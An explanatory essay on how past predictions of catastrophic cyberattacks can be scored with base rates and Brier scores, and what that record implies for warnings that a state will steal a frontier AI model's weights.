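# How Past Cyber Predictions Fared, and What They Say About Warnings of AI Model Theft

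## The warning about stolen AI models and the two records it is judged by

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Whoever has the copy can run the model. Some officials, researchers and AI companies warn that a state will sooner or later steal a frontier model this way, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time. In June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe accused America's adversaries of trying to steal US advances in AI, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists intrusion by state hackers among the risks in the filing for its stock market launch, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

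The history of cyber predictions gives reasons both to discount the warning about stolen AI models and to heed it. Experts have predicted digital catastrophes for about thirty years, and the worst of them have not happened. But experts also underestimated some of the largest state intrusions of recent years. Readers need to sort through this history before they can use it to judge the warning.

In April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. A company that wants to answer yes has to take people and time away from building its next model. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The same report, published in The Indian Express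 as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, quotes a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, who wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

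### What a thief would get

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. A program sets them during training by running the model on enormous quantities of text and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. The developer ends up with a file of weights, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model.

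The file is expensive to make but cheap to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, so processing a 100,000-word novel would cost under 70 cents. The figures are old, and newer models have long since overtaken these, but they show why a thief might prefer copying a model to training one. A thief would also need the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND did not consider this much of an obstacle, because the architecture is a smaller secret that more employees have to know, and an attacker might work it out from the weights.

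Someone who runs a copy of the model on their own machines also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers normally use a frontier model through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

However, a stolen model loses value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, a rival could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the original computation. Theft therefore saves a rival time more than it provides a permanent advantage, and the value of that time depends on how close the race is and what the model can do.

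Officials and newspapers also use the word "theft" for acts that don't involve taking a model's weights. The most common is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This copies some of the other model's abilities without requiring its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of requests. China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

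Stealing know-how is also different from stealing a model, though it can help a rival build one. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can keep its weights together on guarded servers, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are therefore in one respect easier to protect. Their size also gives a defender some chance of noticing when someone copies them out, since RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes.

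AI models have been taken before, however. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. In October 2026 intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, reached some partly built models belonging to customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). The warning discussed here is narrower, because it concerns a state stealing a frontier model whose developer meant to keep the weights private.

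### Disruption, espionage and pre-positioning

Weight theft is one of several kinds of cyber operation, and much of the confusion about past predictions comes from lumping them together. Disruption means stopping, damaging or destroying a system. Espionage means copying information, usually while trying to stay unseen. Pre-positioning means gaining lasting access to a system to be able to disrupt it later.

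TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* covers a report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The report describes attacks on two AI data centres. In one, attackers stole intellectual property, which is espionage. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut the whole site for months, which is attempted disruption. The brothers heard both accounts from officials and data-centre operators, and TIME does not name either site. US agencies accuse the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of pre-positioning by infiltrating American power, water and communications networks so that it could cripple them in a crisis.

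The kinds differ in what outsiders can see. People notice when a power station stops, but a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not find out for years, if ever. Pre-positioning is even harder to judge, because defenders who find the intruder still have to infer what the access was for.

A breach in November 2026 shows how little the public may know even after an attack is discovered. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that someone had broken into an unclassified system that analysts use to study news reports and social media. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the breach disrupted the network and that early signs pointed to China, but no official would say who was responsible or whether any data had been taken. Someone keeping a tally of attacks could record the disruption immediately but would have to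 wait for confirmation before recording any espionage.

Weight theft is a form of espionage, but the harm people fear from it often is not. Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons". Alongside a warning about theft, that comparison implies two predictions, that a state will copy a model and that somebody will then do great harm with it. These need separate evidence, because a state might well use a stolen model only to catch up with its competitors. The history of cyber forecasting also bears on each prediction differently.

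### The two camps

Defence secretaries, intelligence chiefs and security consultants have predicted cyber catastrophe since the early 1990s. Power stations, banks and hospitals depend on networked computers, those computers have flaws, and hostile states pay skilled people to find them. The people making these predictions conclude that one of those states will eventually use such flaws to do damage on the scale of a military attack. Their best-known failed prediction is the "cyber Pearl Harbor", a devastating surprise attack that American officials have warned of for decades and that has not happened.

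Skeptics, many of them scholars of war and intelligence, say the threat is inflated. They argue that breaking into a system is much easier than disabling it at the right moment and for a useful length of time, and that a government that wants to destroy a bridge can bomb it. They could point to Ukraine in 2022, where Russia did not deliver the decisive cyberattack that many had expected. The skeptics' best-known failure concerns quieter operations. Calling the threat exaggerated did little to prepare anyone for the scale of SolarWinds, the Russian espionage campaign that came to light in 2020, or of the later intrusions by China's "Typhoon" groups.

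Sceptics also ask who profits from alarm, and the same question applies to AI. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral announced that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government and to companies, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) says that a frightening report is its best advertising. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought that Cathedral had found something big.

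Writers on the subject often call the first camp's predictions alarmist and the second camp's deflationary. These terms describe how serious a threat was predicted to be, not whether the prediction came true.

### A forecaster's record and an event's frequency

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone has chosen as comparable. Suppose a student wants to know how likely her bicycle is to be stolen this year. Last year, 100 students in her building owned bicycles, and 8 of the bicycles were stolen. With the building as the reference class, the base rate is 8 percent. But 20 of the 100 students left their bicycles at the railway station overnight, and 5 of those bicycles were stolen there. If she plans to use the station too, those 20 are a better reference class, and the same year's thefts give a base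 rate of 25 percent.

Her uncle, meanwhile, tells every student in the building that somebody will steal their bicycle. Last year he was wrong 92 times out of 100, but that does not mean her bicycle is safe. Because he warns everyone, his warning gives her no information about her bicycle in particular, so her estimate of the risk stays at 8 percent. A flatmate who told everyone not to worry would have been right 92 times out of 100, but equally uninformative.

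The caretaker is more selective. He warned 10 students, and 4 of them had their bicycles stolen. He too was wrong more often than he was right, but 40 percent of the students he warned lost their bicycles, five times the rate for the building. His warnings are useful because he gave them to half of the students who later lost a bicycle (4 of 8) and to only about 7 percent of those who did not (6 of 92).

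A person's track record shows how far to move from the base rate when they give a warning. If the record is poor enough, the warning should not change the listener's estimate, which stays at the base rate rather than falling to zero. People who dismiss a new cyber warning because the old ones failed tend to overlook this. Accepting a new warning because the sceptics missed something is a similar mistake in the other direction, since the sceptics' errors do not by themselves show that the people giving the warning can tell a real danger from an imagined one.

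A list of predictions can't show how often an event happens. If fifty officials predict the same attack and it never comes, the list gains fifty failures for one event that didn't happen. An intrusion that nobody predicted counts as an event but may not appear on the list. Forecasters also talk more about blackouts than about stolen files.

Estimates of how likely weight theft is depend heavily on the choice of reference class. The base rate is very low for catastrophic cyberattacks and much higher for attempts by states to copy valuable secrets from companies. The second class looks like the closer match because weight theft is espionage, though weights are larger and probably better guarded than most of what spies take.

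Break-ins at AI companies seem an even closer comparison, but two cases cannot give a base rate for the theft of model weights, whether zero or any other figure. In July 2026, three months before Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours and spent less than $3,000 on AI usage. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach its weights, and OpenAI says that the repository does not contain the weights of its models. The intruders in both cases were researchers who wanted to demonstrate a weakness, rather than a state trying to steal a model. Both cases also became public because the intruders got in, so they cannot show how many other attempts there were or how those ended.

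## Turning a prediction into something that can be scored

A prediction is easy to score when it names who will be affected, covers a fixed period, and has an outcome that everyone can see. Cyber predictions rarely meet these conditions. An official may warn of a devastating attack without saying what would count as devastating or when to expect it, and listeners can then call the warning right or wrong as they please. To prevent this, the scorer has to make several decisions in a fixed order, most of them before checking what happened.

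### Collecting and coding the predictions

The first decision is which predictions to collect. A mechanical rule, such as taking every prediction of a cyberattack in testimony to Congress between two dates, is fairer than choosing the predictions people still talk about. Those are easy to find, but people tend to remember predictions that failed badly or came true dramatically, so the sample would be skewed. Applying the rule takes a lot of reading, and many of the statements will be too vague to score. The scorer should report how many were set aside, because a forecaster with 10 usable predictions out of 200 has taken few risks. Collecting predictions only from surveys avoids most of the vagueness but leaves out the officials whose warnings influence budgets.

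For each prediction, the scorer records the speaker, the date, the event, its size, the deadline and the probability. The deadline and probability are most often left blank. The scorer should take the wording from the speaker's own text, since headlines often make the claim stronger.

Many political warnings have no deadline, and there are three ways to handle them. Dropping them leaves only warnings that can be scored, but it rewards vagueness, because a speaker who never gives a date can never be marked wrong. Imposing a deadline makes them scoreable, but the speaker never agreed to it. Counting them as open is closest to what the speaker said, but an open warning can never fail, so a tally that adds such warnings only when they come true will overstate how accurate the speakers were. A sensible compromise is to list undated warnings separately and score them with both a five-year and a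 ten-year deadline, to show whether the choice of deadline changes the result.

A prediction without a probability poses a similar problem, because one person may use "likely" for 55 percent and another for 85 percent. The scorer can ignore the strength of the wording and count only whether the event happened, but this treats a hunch and a firm conviction alike. The scorer can instead convert the words into numbers, using one table for all speakers, and then repeat the calculation with a second table to see whether the result changes.

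The prediction next needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for what would make it true or false, and by when. The criterion should name the estimate that will settle any dispute about size, because estimates of the same attack can differ enormously, and a scorer who hasn't chosen a source in advance could pick whichever figure suits the argument. For example, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware in June 2017 through a tax program that companies in Ukraine used, and it spread to businesses around the world. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* (2017) cited a count of $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by then. In 2018, WIRED reported a White House assessment of more than $10 billion (quoted in Xanni, 2018).

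The threshold can be a sum of money or a share of the economy. A sum is easier to check, but the same loss hurts a small country more. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, mentions a proposal by insurance scholars to call a single event severe if it costs between 0.2 and 2 percent of a country's annual output. He puts Ukraine's losses from NotPetya at up to $560 million. A loss that large would fall short of any threshold in the billions, but it would pass the 0.2 percent mark, because $560 million is 0.2 percent of $280 billion and Ukraine's economy was much smaller than that in 2017.

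The scorer also has to decide whether to score a prediction by its literal wording or its apparent intent. Literal scoring treats all speakers alike, but a careless word can change the verdict. Scoring by intent avoids absurd verdicts but lets the scorer's sympathies influence the result. The safer approach is to score literally and note the cases where intent would change the result.

Two coders should then fill in the record and apply the criterion for each prediction without seeing each other's answers. Ideally, they don't know who the speaker is, and they finish recording the predictions before anyone looks up the outcomes. Pew Research Center's expert survey *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) contains a response that two coders could easily record differently. Dave Kissoondoyal, a company head, answered "yes" when asked whether a major cyberattack would cause widespread harm by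 2025, but then wrote, "I would not say that a major cyber attack will have caused widespread harm". One coder might go by his answer and the other by his explanation.

The share of cases on which two coders agree exaggerates how well the criterion works, because they would agree on some by chance. Suppose two coders each judge 80 of 100 predictions false and 20 true, and they agree on 86. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). They therefore agreed on 18 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, or 56 percent. This measure is Cohen's kappa. If it is low, the criterion is probably vague, and the coders should rewrite it and code the predictions again. They can settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, though the more confident coder may win regardless of who is right. Or they can keep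 both verdicts, which is untidy but lets readers see how much the score depends on the disagreements.

### The four outcomes and the Brier score

A yes-or-no prediction can end in four ways.

| | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster predicted it | Hit | False alarm |
| The forecaster did not predict it, or predicted that it would not happen | Miss | Correct rejection |

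The caretaker had 4 hits, 6 false alarms, 4 misses and 86 correct rejections. Cyber records usually lack a count of correct rejections, because nobody lists the attacks that no one predicted and that never happened. A survey avoids this problem if it asks everyone the same question and records both yes and no answers.

The table treats a forecaster who was 55 percent sure like one who was 99 percent sure. The Brier score takes confidence into account:

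Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores for several predictions are averaged, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so misplaced confidence is heavily penalized. Exaggerating also worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by saying 100 percent.

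A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, which is a natural benchmark but a very easy one to beat when events are rare. With 8 bicycles in 100 stolen, someone who gave every student the building's base rate of 8 percent would score 0.074 without knowing anything about any particular bicycle. If the caretaker had said 40 percent for the students he warned and 4 percent for the rest, he would have scored 0.062. His knowledge of the building would have improved the score only from 0.074 to 0.062, and a comparison with 0.25 would hide how small that improvement is.

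### The Pew canvass and the cost of NotPetya

Between November 2013 and January 2014, Pew and Elon University invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public to answer questions about the future of the internet. One question was whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have done "widespread harm" to a nation's security and its ability to protect itself and its population. The organisers defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or property losses, damage or theft worth "tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61 percent said yes and 39 percent said no.

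This prediction is much better suited to scoring than most because it has a deadline and a threshold. It is weaker as evidence about experts in general, because the respondents chose to take part and a third gave their main area of interest as "other". Pew Research Center therefore called the exercise a canvass rather than a survey and warned against projecting the results onto any wider group.

NotPetya is the obvious candidate for the event. The US and British governments blamed Russia for it in February 2018, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018). NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its makers had not kept track of the keys needed to unlock them. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some of its vaccines.

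The argument for answering "yes" adds losses that the White House may have left out of its figure of more than $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that customers of eight large firms disrupted by NotPetya lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the eight firms themselves reported losing. If the White House figure includes none of these customer losses, the total is about $17 billion.

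That is close to "tens of billions", though a strict reading requires at least $20 billion. The $7.3 billion comes from the economists' July 2021 revision of their study. A year earlier, their estimate was $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020). Someone resolving the question in the summer of 2020 could have reached a total of $25 billion and answered "yes", but the same calculation a year later would have fallen short of $20 billion.

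One reason to answer "no" is that the $10 billion estimate is shaky. Johansmeyer could trace only $4.9 billion of it to particular victims, and even some of the traceable losses are uncertain. Merck's, for example, was $670 million in the economists' table but about $1.7 billion by the insurance claims that Johansmeyer used. The wording of the question is a stronger reason. Pew asked about harm to *a nation's* security and ability to defend itself, but NotPetya's damage was spread over more than 60 countries. Ukraine, Russia's intended target, lost at most $560 million, which is less than 6 percent of the $10 billion.

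Because the question includes the word "theft", stolen information could also justify a "yes". One respondent, Christian Huitema of Microsoft, wrote that thefts of trade secrets were already having an impact "well worth tens of billions of dollars". If those thefts count, the event had happened before anyone answered, and there was nothing left to predict. They probably shouldn't count, because years of separate thefts by different groups are not "a major cyber attack". A single espionage campaign could qualify in principle, but someone would have to put a dollar value on copied information that its owner still has. A stolen AI model would be hard to value for the same reason.

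On balance, the question resolves as "no". On current estimates, NotPetya falls below the strict threshold, and it clearly fails the test of harm to one nation. A scorer who gave more weight to theft could defend leaving the question unresolved. The case for "yes" is weaker, but strong enough to justify calculating the score for that outcome too.

Calculating a Brier score requires probabilities, and Pew didn't ask for any. The 61 percent is the share of respondents who answered "yes". If all 1,642 had thought the chance was 55 percent, they might all have answered "yes", making the share 100 percent. Their comments suggest a wide range of confidence. David Clark of MIT thought the odds were "not zero, only low". Paul Saffo, a forecaster at Stanford, wanted a button marked "Maybe", and the futurist Jamais Cascio wrote that his answer could be yes or no, depending on how one understood the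 question.

One way forward is to assume that "yes" means 75 percent and "no" means 25 percent. If the event did not occur, each "yes" earns 0.75² = 0.5625 and each "no" earns 0.25² = 0.0625. The average is

0.61 × 0.5625 + 0.39 × 0.0625 = 0.3675, or about 0.37.

If the event did occur, the two scores change places:

0.61 × 0.0625 + 0.39 × 0.5625 = 0.2575, or about 0.26.

Both scores are worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Respondents would do badly even if the majority was right, because the 39 percent who said "no" would raise the average score. Other assumptions about what the answers meant give different results.

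| Meaning of "yes" and "no" | Average score if the event did not occur | Average score if it did |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

If the event did not occur, the respondents score worse than 0.25 whatever probability above 50 percent "yes" stands for. If it did occur, they beat 0.25 as long as "yes" means between 50 and 72 percent and "no" means the remainder. So the unfavourable verdict depends on the assumed probabilities only if the event occurred.

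Scoring the group as a single forecaster is also defensible. At 75 and 25 percent, the average forecast is 55.5 percent, which earns 0.31 if the event did not occur and 0.20 if it did. These penalties are smaller than those from scoring each member separately, because optimistic and pessimistic forecasts partly cancel out when averaged. This method measures how useful the group's combined opinion was, rather than how well its typical member did.

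### The World Economic Forum's two-year warning

In January 2023 many newspapers and websites reported a more alarming result from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*. The Forum had asked how likely it was that geopolitical instability would lead to a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" within two years. Respondents could choose "not very likely", "moderately likely" or "very likely". Among cyber leaders, the people in charge of security at their organisations, 93 percent chose "moderately likely" or "very likely", split almost evenly between the two. Among business leaders, 86 percent chose one of those two answers.

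The scale made a high figure easier to reach, since two of its three answers counted towards the headline figure. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent could reasonably have picked "moderately likely". The wording then grew stronger with repetition. In the report's summary, 91 percent of all respondents thought a catastrophe was "at least somewhat likely". The press release, the World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), shortened this to "likely" and in places changed the "event" to a "cyberattack". It also referred to surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 300 experts and executives, although the survey had 117 responses. In iTnews's *A catastrophic global cyber attack could happen in the next two years* (2023), the leaders believed a global attack was "imminent".

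These changes affect what would count as a hit. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. This could not count under the press release's wording because it was not an attack. It was a far-reaching cyber event under the survey's wording, but it still fails because geopolitical instability did not cause it.

The Forum never defined "catastrophic", so the scorer has to supply a threshold. NotPetya is a reasonable minimum, given that Johansmeyer thinks the world absorbed its cost easily. He also calls it the most significant cyber event since 2008, which implies that nothing in 2023 or 2024 surpassed it. By that standard, the prediction resolves as "no" in January 2025. A scorer could reach "yes" with a much lower threshold, but would then have to explain why so many earlier incidents were not also catastrophes.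 The respondents probably had something exceptional in mind, because only 43 percent of organisational leaders thought it likely that an attack would materially affect their own organisation in the same two years.

Of the 93 percent of cyber leaders who thought the event likely, only the half or so who said "very likely" can fairly be said to have raised a false alarm, because something "moderately likely" often fails to happen. The Brier score also depends on the probability assigned to each answer. With 80, 50 and 20 percent for the three answers, the cyber leaders score between 0.41 and 0.42, which is poor. With 60, 30 and 10 percent, they score about 0.21 and beat the mark of 0.25. The survey therefore cannot show how badly its respondents judged the risk, even though the event did not happen.

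### How scoring goes wrong

A careful procedure can still produce a misleading record, most often because the compiler remembers only the famous failures. For example, the summary "experts predicted a cyber catastrophe by 2025" leaves out the roughly 640 people in the Pew Research Center canvass who said there wouldn't be one. Two signs of this fault are a list with many false alarms but hardly any correct rejections, and a compiler who cannot explain how they chose the predictions.

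People also tend to change the threshold after the event. Jason Pontin, then the editor of MIT Technology Review, told Pew that a cyber "Pearl Harbor" had already happened with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but he conceded that it did not reach Pew's threshold. Sceptics can raise the threshold, for instance by deciding after NotPetya that only an attack with deaths would have been serious. Sometimes people substitute a condition for an event. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), 71 percent of cyber leaders at a 2024 meeting believed that small organisations had reached "a critical tipping point" in their ability to protect themselves. Even if they were right, this is not the catastrophic event that the Forum had asked about two years earlier. The scorer can catch such changes by checking whether the proposed event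 meets the criterion as written.

Repeated warnings can also make one prediction look like several. The Forum's survey appeared again in Feingold's article on the Forum's website, *Experts at Davos 2023 call for a global response* (2023), and in Infosecurity Magazine's *#WEF23* (2023), under a headline about an "imminent" catastrophe. With the report, the press release and iTnews, that makes five documents, which could be miscounted as five failed predictions even though they all report the same answers to one question. The 1,642 Pew respondents were also all predicting the same outcome, so reversing the verdict on NotPetya would reverse every one of their results. The remedy is to trace each warning to its origin and group those that share a source, an event and a deadline.

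Warnings that work are the hardest predictions to score. If officials predict an attack, companies may improve their defences, and the attack may fail or never take place. The scorer then records a false alarm, even though the warning helped stop the attack. One reason Robert Bell gave for answering "no" to Pew was that most industrialised nations had made responding to the threat a priority. In the Forum's survey, 74 percent of leaders said geopolitical instability had already influenced their security strategy moderately or substantially. Ukraine's preparations before the 2022 invasion raise the same issue.

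Accepted without evidence, this argument would excuse every failed warning. The evidence should show that defenders changed something because of the warning, that they did so in time, and that attackers then tried and failed. Records of blocked attempts are the best support. Organisations that ignored the warning are also a useful comparison. If they came to no harm either, better defences probably don't explain why the attack never came.

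Even that comparison can mislead when the victims share a network. Before the NotPetya attack began, Microsoft had released a fix for one of the flaws the malware exploited, but many firms had not installed it. As Crosignani and colleagues explain, the malware could enter through an unprotected computer, collect passwords from it and use them to reach computers that did have the fix. Some of those who had heeded the warning therefore suffered too, and a scorer comparing them with those who hadn't would have underestimated the fix's value. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating their assumptions, for example by predicting an attack "unless utilities replace these controllers". If the utilities do replace them, the scorer voids the prediction instead of counting it for or against the forecaster.

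## Scoring warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack

Fifty years after Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941, people who worried about computer security began to warn of an electronic version. Winn Schwartau, a security analyst, used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991, though others also have a claim to coining it. "Cyber" later replaced "electronic". The warning is now 35 years old, long enough to score, but hardly anyone who gave it said what would count as a Pearl Harbor or when to expect one.

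### The warnings of the 1990s

In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler claimed that terrorists or hostile states would not need to blow up the World Trade Center, because they could shut down the whole banking system by computer "if they want to". He quoted a former intelligence official who said he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), by the communication scholar Sean Lawson, collects this and many similar claims. It would be easy to tell whether the banking system had shut down, but a claim about what attackers can do is hard to refute, because if no attack comes, Toffler's defenders can say that nobody wanted to try.

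Ronald Gove of Science Applications International, a defence contractor, was vaguer. "I believe we are facing an electronic Pearl Harbor," he told a conference on information warfare in 1995, according to a database of predictions kept by Elon University. He thought an attacker needed only a PC, a modem, some skill and a lot of patience. He gave no date and described the harm only as "a lot of damage".

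The evidence behind such warnings was thin, as some of the people worried about the threat admitted. A passage in the U.S. Congress's *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996) calls the potential threat "extremely disturbing" but concedes that the known incidents were little help in estimating it, because most of the attackers investigators had identified were the least competent kind and a state would presumably do better. This is a reasonable argument about breaking in, but it doesn't show that a state could turn a break-in into a catastrophe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*, Senator Sam Nunn, who also spoke of an electronic Pearl Harbor, said that Defense Department systems were attacked about 250,000 times a year and that more than half of the attempts succeeded. If he was right, more than 125,000 intrusions a year were succeeding without causing a catastrophe.

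In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the country might one day face an electronic Pearl Harbor. It recommended spending $3 billion over five years on defences, as Government Executive (1997) reported. In March 1999 the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told a Senate hearing that such an attack was a credible threat, according to an article on the security site HITB. A posting that month on the Interesting People mailing list quotes Representative Curtis Weldon as saying it was not a matter of if but "a matter of when". Weldon sounded certain, but he committed himself to very little, because anything with a small chance of happening each year will probably happen eventually.

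George Smith disputed such warnings in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), answering the question in his title with "Not likely". He described the event he was rejecting as nationwide blackouts, a looted national treasury, dead telephones and unresponsive emergency services. That detail makes his prediction easier to score than those of most of the people he criticised, and no such event happened in the next ten years. He did less well on smaller matters. Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, points out that several actions Smith thought unlikely or harmless have since occurred.

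### Clarke's fifteen minutes and Panetta's warnings

In 2010 Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and Robert Knake published a book with a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts or destroys all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands. The threshold is very clear, but a scenario describes what might happen and can be useful for planning even if it is improbable. Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, went further and predicted that a cyberattack could exceed the impact of the September 11 attacks "by an order of magnitude". He didn't specify whether he meant deaths or dollars.

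Leon Panetta, who made the warning famous, said at his confirmation hearing as defence secretary in June 2011 that "the next Pearl Harbor that we confront could very well be a cyberattack", one that crippled the power grid and the country's security and financial systems (quoted in Trautman, 2016, *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*). His statement describes the form that the next Pearl Harbor might take, but doesn't predict that there will be one.

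A year later Senator Lindsey Graham asked Panetta a much better question. He listed events, including shutting down financial or power systems and releasing chemicals from plants or water from dams, and asked how likely one of them was in the next five years, according to Hot Air's *Panetta warns of a cyber-Pearl Harbor* (2012). Breaking Defense's *Senate Appropriators Grill SecDef Panetta About Sequester* (2012) reported that Panetta declined to give odds but said that the technology to paralyse the country already existed and that "there's a high risk".

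The five years Graham asked about ended on 13 June 2017, and none of the events he described had happened in the United States. NotPetya came two weeks later and would not have met his threshold either. Panetta's answer was therefore a false alarm, though how wrong it was depends on what he meant by "high risk". If he meant a 70 percent chance, his Brier score is 0.49. But risk managers usually consider the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, and they might call a 10 percent chance of national paralysis a high risk. If Panetta meant that, his score is 0.01, and he judged the danger well.

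None of the other warnings has missed a deadline, because the speakers never set one. That does not help a listener who has to decide how soon to act. Graham's exchange with Panetta suggests that asking for a deadline was reasonable, since one question from a senator was enough to produce one.

Panetta described the event most fully in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (October 2012), a speech to business executives in New York. He said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the grid across large parts of the country. A cyber Pearl Harbor would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and would "paralyze and shock the nation". People who quote the speech often leave out his statement that the most destructive scenarios involve several cyberattacks "in combination with a physical attack". A scorer who took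 that statement literally might have to count a conventional war that included some hacking, even if bombs did all the damage. Most of his listeners probably did not understand the warning that way, and later writers have not used it that way.

### A warning meant to prompt action

In the speech, Panetta asked Congress to pass the stalled Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and called the time "a pre-9/11 moment". He later said he had also wanted to show the leaders of the new Cyber Command that the Defense Department supported them, financially and otherwise, according to C4ISRNET's *How Leon Panetta's Cyber Pearl Harbor warning shaped Cyber Command* (2019). In 2021, he compared such language to "a club across the head" for someone who won't pay attention, in CyberScoop's *What gets lost in 'cyber Pearl Harbor'-style rhetoric*.

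Panetta's own words support the defence that he meant the Pearl Harbor analogy to prompt action. But that defence weakens the warning as evidence. If an official picks a phrase because it will get attention, we learn little from the phrase about how probable he thinks the event is. Panetta's admirers therefore can't reasonably excuse the speech as rhetoric and also credit it as a forecast. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) describes the use of Pearl Harbor to "add urgency" as a form of threat inflation.

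Increased spending on cybersecurity does not establish a stronger version of the defence, that the warning led to precautions that stopped the attack. The task force of 1997 had asked for $3 billion over five years, and by 2012 the Defense Department was spending more than that on cybersecurity every year. Panetta himself did not think the precautions were sufficient. *Former CIA Director Warns of 'Cyber-Pearl Harbor'* (Vizard, 2013) reported that in October 2013 he still thought the prospect of a cyber Pearl Harbor very high unless industry and government could work together more closely.

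The rhetoric may also have done harm. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told CyberScoop that talk of cyber war makes ordinary organisations feel they can do nothing to protect themselves. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that the United States had built "a cyber Maginot Line" around its infrastructure and that its opponents had gone around it, referring to Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Lewis's argument is plausible, but nobody knows whether the government would have noticed that operation sooner if officials had talked less about attacks on power stations.

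### The closest real events

Each part of Panetta's description can be compared with actual attacks. Stuxnet caused physical destruction before he spoke, but only of centrifuges in Iran. The Shamoon virus, which he mentioned in the speech, had already ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and the company had to do business on paper for a time.

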